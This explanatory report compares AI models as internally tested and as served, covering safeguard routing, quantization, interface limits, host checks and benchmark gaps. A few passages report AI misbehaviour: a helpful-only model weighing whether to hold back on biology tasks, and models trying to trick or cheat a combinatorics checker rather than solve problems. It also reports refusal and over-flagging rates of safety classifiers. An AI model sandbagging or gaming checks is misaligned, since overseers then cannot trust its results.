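Anthropic's launch announcement says that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Anthropic tuned them cautiously to release the model sooner, so they would flag some harmless requests. Even an accurate filter flags harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, a filter that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 999 harmless requests.

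The 5% figure is an average, and the rate varied widely between users. Opus 4.8 answered most biology and chemistry requests sent to Fable 5, so a biologist might rarely have reached Fable 5, the stronger model. When Anthropic used automated investigators to provoke misuse, Opus 4.8 took over in more than half of the conversations. On the ExploitBench security test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

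### What the two configurations scored

Anthropic gives separate scores for both configurations on five capability tests. For Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks using office and business software, the table shows the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once or every time in three attempts. All figures are percentages:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
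| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (terminal tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| Toolathlon, average | 61.7 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| Toolathlon, at least once | 66.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Toolathlon, every time | 58.3 | 55.6 | 48.1 |

On four of the tests, the safeguards made almost no difference. The Toolathlon gaps amount to two or three tasks.

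Terminal-Bench is the exception. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. If the remaining trials succeeded at Mythos 5's rate of 88%, the ones Opus 4.8 finished succeeded only about 70% of the time, well below its usual 82.7%. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or switching models partway through may have lowered the success rate. The 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could also be due to chance. Each configuration had 445 trials, and if those were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.3 points.

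An API customer who had not enabled switching to Opus 4.8 would probably have scored much lower. If every blocked trial counted as a failure and the other 79.1% succeeded 88% of the time, the score would be 0.791 × 88, or 69.6. The same weights could score 88.0, 84.3 or about 70, depending on how the provider treats flagged requests.

Most of the other headline scores in Anthropic's summary belong to one configuration only:

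| Subject | Mythos 5 only | Fable 5 only |
|---|---|---|
| Math and physics | ArxivMath 78.5; RiemannBench 55.0; CritPt 28.6 | – |
| Expert questions and web research | Humanity's Last Exam 59.0 (64.5 with tools); BrowseComp 88.0 (93.3 with several agents) | – |
| Biology and health | BioMysteryBench 83.9 (46.1 on hard problems); HealthBench 62.7; HealthBench Professional 66.0 | – |
| Charts, documents and images | CharXiv 88.9 (93.5 with tools) | GDP.pdf 29.8; Blueprint-Bench 2 38.6 |
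| Reasoning over long inputs | GraphWalks 91.1 and 99.96 | – |
| Programming | – | FrontierCode Diamond 29.3 |
| Office and legal work | Legal Agent Benchmark, public tasks 16.9 | Legal Agent Benchmark, private tasks 13.3; OfficeQA Pro 57.9; AutomationBench 17.4; GDPval-AA 1932 (a rating, not a percentage) |

Outside companies ran most of the tests in the Fable 5 column. The two legal scores come from different sets of tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards. The OfficeQA Pro scores aren't directly comparable either. Mythos 5 scored 67.1 in Anthropic's run, where it read the documents as text, but Fable 5 had to read them as images in the outside test.

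The biology scores are the most likely to mislead a Fable 5 user. On the hard problems in BioMysteryBench, Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 and Mythos 5 scored 46.1. A user whose questions went to Opus 4.8 should expect results closer to the lower score. Fable 5 scored lower even on LAB-Bench FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures, because biology images triggered the classifiers. Anthropic reports the drop but not its size.

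The largest gap is in cybersecurity. On a test of exploiting known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic published no cybersecurity scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers triggered so consistently that its performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. They also triggered on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding a program from its compiled version, so Anthropic reports only the Mythos 5 result. In a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them on, Fable 5 made no progress on the cybersecurity tests.

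Anthropic also ran both configurations through its tests of harmful and sensitive requests. These are the results through the API without standing instructions, in percent, with Mythos 5 first and Fable 5 second:

| Subject | Harmful or risky requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Long conversations handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policy areas | 97.09 / 96.94 | 0.03 / 0.01 | – |
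| Child safety | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 89 / 88 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.67 / 99.34 | 0 / 0 | 54 / 58 |
| Disordered eating | 97.88 / 97.88 | 0 / 0 | – |
| Elections | 100 / 99.33 | 0 / 0 | – |

The scores are nearly the same because most of this caution comes from training. Mythos 5 handled about 97% of harmful requests safely with no outside safeguards, so it still refuses many requests on its own. Fable 5's very low refusal rate doesn't show how often users reached the stronger model, because the test presumably counted a flagged request as answered if Opus 4.8 answered it.

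On these tests, standing instructions changed Fable 5's behavior more than the classifiers did. With the instructions from Anthropic's website, it handled 96% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm well, up from 58%. Across all policy areas, it handled 98.51% of harmful requests safely, up from 96.94%, but it also refused 0.49% of harmless ones, up from 0.01%.

### Restrictions that users could not see

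At launch, the restriction on building frontier AI models worked differently from the others. The original *System Card*, as quoted by a reader, says that Anthropic had decided to limit the model's effectiveness on such requests and that the restriction would "not be visible to the user". It lists pretraining systems, networks of computers for training, and AI chip design as examples of affected work.

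This safeguard changed the model's abilities while the model was running. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, so a safeguard can weaken a model without changing its saved weights. Someone testing Fable 5 on an affected task could also have recorded a poor result without any sign that a safeguard had caused it.

The card's changelog lists a new version of the safeguard on June 11, two days after launch. From then on, Opus 4.8 also took over flagged requests of this kind, under the same rules as for the other subjects.

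Safeguards can keep changing after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, another Claude model. Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Test results for a public configuration therefore need a date as well as a model name.

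Access can also differ by product. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. These customers get some of the restricted model's abilities without direct access to it.

### Versions trained without refusals

A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions without refusal training. Xu and colleagues did the same for Apertus. A helpful-only version has different weights from the released model, whereas Mythos 5 differs from Fable 5 only in its outside safeguards.

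Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 when experts probed it for help with chemical and biological weapons, and for some automated tests of the same risk. It used the finished Mythos 5 where refusals were unlikely to interfere. In one such exercise, biologists each teamed up with an AI specialist and had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

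A model can still show signs of reluctance without the training to refuse. In some automated biology tests, the helpful-only version, which lacks that training, considered in its written reasoning whether to refuse or hold back. It generally completed the tasks anyway, and Anthropic found no case where this had clearly made the work worse. But holding back would be harder to detect if the model didn't write about it, so these tests could still underestimate what the model can do.

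A result from a helpful-only model can show that a dangerous ability probably exists in the public model's weights, even if ordinary users can't reach it. That matters if someone steals the weights or the safeguards fail. Anthropic describes breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

In September, on a test of running influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher level of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. The result also does not show how the public product would respond, because Fable 5.1 might refuse the same request or send it to another model.

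The helpful-only version and the finished Mythos 5 may also differ in ability. Anthropic expected them to be about equally capable in the areas that matter for risk, but did not compare them directly. The finished model had more training, which could have made it stronger, but safety training could have weakened its reasoning somewhat. Researchers could measure any such loss by testing helpful-only and safety-trained models from the same point in training on ordinary reasoning problems.

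## Compression, reasoning limits and other conditions of serving

After training a model, a provider has to run it for many users at once, at a price they will pay. To save money and time, the provider may round the model's weights or limit how long it can reason. The provider also decides what users can send and what they can see.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. With b bits, a weight can take 2^b different values, so 4 bits allow 16 values and 3 bits allow 8. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describe a common method, which spaces the allowed values evenly across a small group of weights, often 128 of them. The distance between neighboring values is

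step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

Each weight then moves to the nearest allowed value. In the made-up group of five weights below, the step is 0.07 at 4 bits, 0.15 at 3 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits. The last row gives the sum of the weights, which is what a layer would compute if every input were 1:

| Original | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
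| −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Sum: −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

At 4 bits the sum barely changes. At 3 bits one weight changes sign, and at 2 bits the sum itself changes sign. A real layer adds thousands of products, so many of the errors cancel, but the rest carry over into later layers and tokens.

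A provider can also round activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers. It can also round the values in the key-value (KV) cache, which stores results for the tokens the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them.

### Short questions and long reasoning

Liu, Sun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1's distilled students and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits preserved accuracy, and rounding only the weights to 4 bits usually cost about a point or less. At 3 bits the losses could be severe. These are the scores, in percent, of the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights, after rounding with a method called AWQ:

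| Test | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 83.5 | 65.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 82.6 | 48.8 |
| AIME, 120 problems (contest math) | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.1 | 4.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 34.3 | 37.9 |
| Average | 47.4 | 32.1 |

The average at full precision was 48.7. At 3 bits, the model kept 79% of its 4-bit score on the short problems of GSM8K but only 14% on the AIME, which takes much longer reasoning. The small gain on GPQA-Diamond is probably due to chance, since the test has only 198 questions.

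The loss depends on the compression method and the model's size as well as the number of bits. When Liu, Sun and colleagues stored the same model's KV cache at 4 bits, one method gave an average of 47.4 and another gave 2.5. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a student with 14 billion weights lost only 4.0% of its average accuracy at 3 bits.

Heavy rounding can also make a model reason for longer. On LiveCodeBench, the same paper found that the 1.5-billion-weight student's reasoning grew from an average of 19,100 tokens to 38,800 at 3 bits, while its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 4.5%. The paper suggests that the extra reasoning contributes to the errors. A provider that stopped answers at 32,768 tokens would lower accuracy further by cutting off many of these before the model finished.

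Researchers disagree about whether milder rounding has this effect. Liu, Sun and colleagues found no increase in length when accuracy was maintained. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found, on a range of tests that included tool use, that models at 4 and 3 bits could write more even when they kept their accuracy. If a 4-bit copy generates tokens 1.5 times as fast but needs 30% more of them, its answer takes 87% as long as the original's, instead of the 67% that the speed per token would suggest. Comparisons should therefore report reasoning length as well as accuracy.

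Further training can repair some of the damage. *Right On Q* (2026) trained Qwen3 models at 2 and 3 bits on text that the rounded models wrote themselves, much as in on-policy distillation. In five of six settings, this method's largest advantage over the best alternative was on AIME or LiveCodeBench. Its 2-bit model with 4 billion weights had a higher average score than 2-bit models with 8 billion weights that other methods produced.

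### The same score with different answers

A rounded model can have the same accuracy as the original and still give different answers. Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted "flips", questions that a model got right before compression and wrong after it, or the other way round. In most of their tests, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original's, but nearly every rounding method caused a significant number of flips.

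Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 60 change from right to wrong and 55 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, although 11.5% of the results have changed. Someone who relied on the 60 lost answers would notice a decline that doesn't show in the average.

Flips were less common on easier tests and in larger models. This makes sense if rounding mostly affects close decisions. A small error is enough to change the answer of a model that gives one option a probability of 51% and another 49%, but a model that is 99% sure would need a much larger one. Earlier research cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) supports this explanation, because 4-bit rounding reduced the probability of the correct answer most on questions where the original model was already unsure.

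### What the interface can hide

Even with exact weights, a user sees only what the interface allows. Each of these conditions can make a model look less able than it is:

| Condition | What it can mask |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | Solving problems that take many steps |
| Short output limit | Long reasoning, and long products such as a whole program |
| Short context limit | Finding and combining facts in long documents |
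| Time-out | Slow work that would have succeeded, such as agent tasks with many commands |
| System prompt (the provider's standing instructions) | Whatever the instructions discourage, such as detailed explanation |
| No tools | Looking up recent facts, exact calculation and testing code |
| No token probabilities | Calibration, and correct answers that the model considers likely but does not choose |
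| No completion mode | Continuing a text directly, and abilities that appear only with a base-model prompt |
| Hidden or summarized reasoning | Sound working behind a wrong or badly formatted answer |

A limit on length or time affects hard problems most, and in OpenAI's distillation experiment a tight limit reversed the ranking of the two student models on one test. A tester should count answers that hit a limit separately from wrong ones, and rerun some of them with a higher limit if the provider allows it. Time-outs also depend on how busy the servers are, so the same test can give different scores at different times of day.

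A tester who can't see token probabilities can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times. If 60 of 100 samples give one answer, its estimated probability is 60%, with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. This works poorly for rare answers, which may not appear in any of the samples.

Without a completion mode, a tester can't start a sentence and have the model continue it. This rules out some checks for memorized test questions and methods such as ASAP, which has a model continue the log of an agent's work.

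Changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show that reasoning effort and standing instructions can affect how well a model performs. According to LeadDev, Anthropic lowered the default effort from "high" to "medium" on March 4, 2026, to reduce waiting times. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that medium effort had given only slightly worse results on most tasks in internal tests. Users soon complained, and Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. On April 16 it added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls. This made the model worse at programming, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. The API was unaffected, so testing the model there would have missed both problems.

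### Losing earlier reasoning

An agent that works for hours builds up a long conversation. To save space, the software around it may shorten old command outputs or replace early messages with a summary. Until recently, the main risk was losing the details the software removed, but the model can now also lose its own reasoning.

日本時事新聞 describes a change OpenAI made with GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The API ties the model's hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, so if an application changes an earlier message, the API drops all the reasoning after that message. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can lower the quality of its answers. OpenAI advises developers to add new messages without editing old ones, and to shorten conversations with its compression feature, which keeps the later reasoning.

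Hiding a model's reasoning is meant to stop other developers from extracting it and training their own models on it. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defenses and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's, which also include new filters. O'Shei (2026) objects to hiding the reasoning in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, because the reasoning often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

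A similar rule for Claude Fable 5.1 makes testing harder. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if the earlier conversation has changed, the API either returns an error or drops the reasoning, depending on what the developer chooses. The API enforces this by default only for accounts created since August 31, 2026, and not at all for Mythos 5.1, so the same agent software could work on an older account and fail on a new one.

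Switching models has a similar effect. When a safety classifier sends a Fable 5.1 conversation to an older model, the older model can't read the earlier reasoning, and the API doesn't report this unless the developer has turned on an extra setting. A poor result after such a switch may be partly due to the missing reasoning.

### One model name, several hosts

Any company can run a model whose weights are public, so several hosts may sell access to the "same" model with different precision, software and limits. Comparing single answers won't reveal these differences, because a model usually picks tokens with some randomness and gives different answers to the same prompt even on one host.

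*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a host's answers with those of a reference copy of the model. The tester gives both the same prompts, collects several answers to each, and measures how much the two sets differ. The tester then pools the answers and repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the host is probably not serving the same model in the same way. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services for Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

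A host can fail the test because of a small rounding difference or because it serves a much weaker model, so a failure doesn't show whether its answers are worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that passing doesn't prove the models are the same, since the test covers only the prompts the tester chose. That study looked at "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. At one of them, models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave different answers from the official versions on math and science questions.

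Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes its own check of other hosts. EvalScope's version of this check, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends Moonshot's test prompts to a host and compares when the model calls a tool, and what it sends to the tool, with results from the official API. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 tool calls by Kimi K2 Thinking on the standard official service, 1,984 on its faster version, and 1,703 on Fireworks, another host. Every call was valid on all three, so checking only the format would have shown no difference. The lower number of calls on Fireworks could still affect an agent's work.

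An old chat template, the file that sets how messages and tool descriptions appear in the prompt, can make a model look worse at using tools even when its weights are unchanged. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular program for running models. It recommends using copies of the model with an updated template.

Moonshot AI's later check, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, covers more than tool calls. It also uses AIME 2025 to test long outputs, because these reveal faults in the KV cache and damage from rounding that short tests miss. This fits the results of Liu, Sun and colleagues, who found much larger losses on the AIME than on GSM8K.

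### Faults that affect only some requests

A model can also get worse on its developer's own servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025:

- Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but a change in how Anthropic spread the traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour.
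- A wrong setting occasionally gave unlikely tokens a high probability. Some users who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Different parts of the calculation used 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and could disagree about which token was most probable. A workaround had hidden a related fault in the method for finding the most probable tokens. When Anthropic removed the workaround, the model could lose its best option altogether.

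An average can understate how badly the first fault affected some users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Once a conversation reached the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too, so a few users had much worse results than the rest.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and partly because the tests were too noisy. Suppose affected requests succeed 60% of the time instead of 80%. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, which is almost impossible to detect. If 16% are affected, it falls by 3.2 points, and Miller estimates that a paired test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a change of that size reliably. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and that these faults were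 accidental. It has since added more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the servers customers use.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of programming answers that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 less capable.

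Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that the tests had measured behavior rather than ability. All the numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They argued that the model had mostly switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "not prime". In the programming test, the June version had put its code between formatting marks, which are useful on a web page but prevent the answer from running as a program.

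The formatting argument was strong, because the June version's code did better than the March version's when Chen, Zaharia and Zou later removed the extra text. The argument about guessing was weaker, because accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about chance, on an equal mix of prime and non-prime numbers. It fell partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked to. The June version may still have been able to check the numbers, but the old prompt no longer got it to do so.

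Neither side could inspect the weights, so neither could establish how much ability the model had lost. As Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted, the change in behavior was still a practical problem for anyone whose software depended on the old answers.

### Checking a served model

When the weights are public, a tester can compare a host with a reference copy in five steps:

1. Run the weights at their published precision, with the developer's chat template and recommended settings.
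2. Choose prompts that include short questions, long reasoning, long documents and tool calls. Keep some of them private, so that a host can't prepare for them.
3. Send the same prompts to both copies, with the same limits and about ten attempts at each. Spread the requests over several days, and record every error, time-out and unfinished answer.
4. Check the test itself first by comparing two sets of answers from the reference copy.
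5. If the host's answers differ, score both sets question by question to see whether they are worse, then change one setting at a time. A reference copy rounded to 4 bits, for example, can show whether rounding would produce the same pattern.

Nobody outside the developer has a reference copy of a closed model. An outsider can still save a fixed set of prompts and answers, rerun the prompts regularly, and ask for a dated version of the model where the API offers one. Running the same prompts through the developer's API and a cloud company's service can reveal differences between hosts, and repeating them on a second account can reveal differences in what customers are served.

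These comparisons can detect a change but can't identify which version matches the original weights. Raising the reasoning effort and the output limit is more useful for estimating ability. If the score is still rising at the highest available setting, the limits are probably still hiding some of the model's ability. If it levels off, any remaining errors could still come from the system prompt, a missing tool or rounding that the user can't change.

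## Measured gaps between internal and released versions

Developers sometimes announce a score for a version that the public can't use, and someone later runs the released version on the same test. If the released version scores lower, the model may have lost ability while being prepared for release. But the two versions may also differ in test-time compute, scaffold or training data, and the test may have changed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are unusual because Anthropic has confirmed that their weights are identical. For most other pairs, outsiders know only some of the differences.

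### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI showed a preview of its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released o3 on April 16, 2025. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tested both on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which each example shows one grid of colored squares turning into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The table combines the preview's results, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), with the released model's, from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). All are for a set of 100 tasks that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

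| Version and setting | Tasks answered | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, 6 samples per task | – | 75.7 |
| Preview, 1,024 samples per task | – | 87.5 |
| Released o3, low effort | – | 41 |
| Released o3, medium effort | 93 | 53 |
| Released o3, high effort | 37 | no official score |

ARC Prize counted the seven missing answers at medium effort as wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's. At high effort, 82% of the 37 answers were right, or about 30 tasks. The score on all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the 63 without answers. It would probably be below 82%, because the answered tasks were easier on average.

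Chance can't explain the gap either. The preview's lower score is 23 points above the released model's medium score, more than three times the standard error of the difference.

ARC Prize lists five differences between the o3 preview and the released o3. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It tuned this model for chat and other products, added the ability to read images, and offered it with less test-time compute than the preview had used. OpenAI also trained the preview on ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but did not train the released model on them directly.

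According to the original announcement, this training material was 75% of the public training set, a collection of practice tasks separate from the test tasks. The April article describes it less precisely as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which might suggest that it included test tasks. Training on similar puzzles could have raised the preview's score without giving it any of the answers. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

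The preview's own results give a rough idea of how much compute matters. It used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, but the expensive setting drew 171 times as many samples, at an estimated $4,560 per task instead of $26. The extra samples added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each doubling. At that rate, going from six samples to one would lower the score by only about 4 points. But the first few samples probably help more than later ones, and the released model may also have reasoned for less than 56,000 tokens per answer.

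These results can't show how much of the gap came from the new weights, the product tuning, less compute or the lack of training on ARC tasks. OpenAI could isolate the effect of compute by running the preview with the released model's token budget, and the effect of ARC training by training a copy of the preview without those tasks, but outsiders can't run either experiment.

### o3 on FrontierMath

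FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of very hard math problems with short final answers. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when most rival models scored around 2% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released o3, and it solved about 10%.

BusinessGhana quotes Epoch AI as suggesting three possible reasons for the gap besides the change of model. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold, used more test-time compute, or tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

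The larger problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later set kept all 180 and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would still score 45/290, or 15.5%. Sampling error is also too small to explain the gap, since the standard error of the difference is less than 4 points.

The evidence for the effect of compute is better. Gülen (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said o3 scored over 25% with "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. If that score came from the preview with less compute, the settings alone could explain the gap, without o3 having become worse at mathematics between December and April. But Epoch AI did not test the preview, so it couldn't rule out a loss from the product tuning.

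OpenAI also had unusual access to the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on the questions. Comparing o3's scores on those 50 questions with its scores on the rest would be a useful check.

OpenAI released a smaller model, o4-mini, at the same time as o3, and it scored between 15% and 19% in Epoch AI's tests. The announced o3 score was therefore 6 to 10 points higher than the score of the best OpenAI model people could use, and 15 points higher than the score of the released o3.

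### Gemini Deep Think at the mathematical olympiad

In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It solved five of the six problems completely, and the contest's coordinators graded the answers. The version that Google then released to subscribers scored 61% on the same problems in Google's internal evaluation, which is about 26 points, or bronze level.

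Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google gave the gold-medal version extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions, and access to a collection of good solutions to other math problems. The model also explored several solutions in parallel before answering. Google called the released model a "variation" of this one, a term that doesn't specify how much of the preparation the two shared.

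The 9-point gap is only a little more than one problem is worth, and Google's staff may have graded differently from the coordinators. In *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, Epoch AI didn't consider the 61% very informative, because five of the six problems were easy to medium by olympiad standards and no gold-level AI system had scored any points on the sixth. Epoch AI instead gave the released version two harder problems from 2024, ten times each, and it solved neither.

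Although the released version did worse than the gold version at the olympiad, it still set records on FrontierMath, scoring 29% on the three easier tiers and 10% on the hardest. The gold version has no FrontierMath score, so it is unclear whether the gap extended to other kinds of mathematics.

### Llama 4 Maverick and an early GPT-4

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score, which put Maverick in second place, came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimized for conversation. The weights available for download were different, and that version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

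The difference came at least partly from tuning for the test. Voters tended to reward the experimental version's long, enthusiastic, emoji-filled answers. The rankings measure what voters liked, so they don't show that the experimental version was better at mathematics or programming. Someone using Maverick in a program that needs short answers might have preferred the released version.

The best-known claim that safety training made a model less capable is an anecdote about GPT-4. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, repeatedly asked early versions of the model to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. In a 2023 talk, Bubeck said the drawings improved as OpenAI continued to train the model, then got worse when OpenAI began training it for safety.

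This is a plausible example of an alignment tax, but it rests on one informal test. Bubeck did not publish a controlled comparison with many prompts and repeated samples from each checkpoint. OpenAI could have changed other parts of training at the same time, and a simpler drawing might reflect a new default style rather than a lost skill. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed during RLHF, so any loss was probably uneven across skills.

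### Unreleased models and research mathematics

By 2026, ordinary math benchmarks could no longer show much difference between the best public models and internal ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Researchers therefore turned to problems whose solutions were unpublished or unknown.

In February 2026, First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, published ten research problems whose solutions were still private. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes giving them to a model that was still in training. OpenAI believed at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. According to The Sociable, the First Proof team had tried public systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, and only two of those systems' proofs were correct.

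OpenAI's attempt had advantages besides a newer model. Its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts for some problems. The difference between five and two may therefore overstate the difference between the models. First Proof limited its next round to publicly available models. Lauren Williams, a member of the team, told Scientific American that a public service had to test such models.

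In a later round in October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave ten new problems to the released model GPT-6 Astra alone and to ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that calls Astra repeatedly and checks its work. Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, the difference could be chance, but an internal model with its own scaffold may have a similar advantage.

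*Results on the same open problems*

*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) provides that year's most direct comparison of internal and released versions. Its benchmark, qtBench, contains 29 problems that were open when they were chosen. In a typical problem, the model receives a list of polynomials and must find a simple rule that explains their coefficients.

One example uses staircase-shaped paths that stay on or above a diagonal. A 3-by-3 grid has five such paths, and the matching polynomial is 1 + 2q + q² + q³. The rule is to count the whole squares between each path and the diagonal. One path has no such squares, two have one, one has two and one has three, which gives the coefficients 1, 2, 1 and 1. For the open problems, the polynomials are known but the rule is not.

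Cainelli and colleagues gave the released GPT-6 Astra, at its "High" setting, two hours on each problem. A program checked each proposed rule against the known polynomials, and a language model judged whether the rule was a real explanation or a trick, such as assigning arbitrary numbers that happen to fit. None of Astra's proposals passed both checks. OpenAI's researchers then used internal models with an internal scaffold and returned proposed solutions to 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues considered 10 genuine, and at least four of the others relied on some form of cheating.

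The score of 10 to 0 is slightly unfair to the released model. Three of the ten results are counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture instead of supplying a rule. The automatic checker accepts only working rules, so it probably couldn't have credited Astra with a counterexample. Without the three counterexamples, the score is 7 to 0. If the two systems were equally good, the chance of the same one winning all seven would be about 1.6%, so the gap is probably real.

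The cause of the gap is much harder to identify. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute its runs used, and those runs can't be repeated. In the baseline runs, Astra often stopped working on problems that seemed too hard and tried to trick the checker instead. A better scaffold might have kept it working, so part of the gap could come from execution.

*The October release*

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 math papers generated by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly 11 for each group. One of the solutions is to a qtBench problem, so the released Astra had tried and failed to solve at least that problem.

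OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. This suggests that the model didn't need an enormous amount of compute for each success, but the average excludes the problems it failed to solve.

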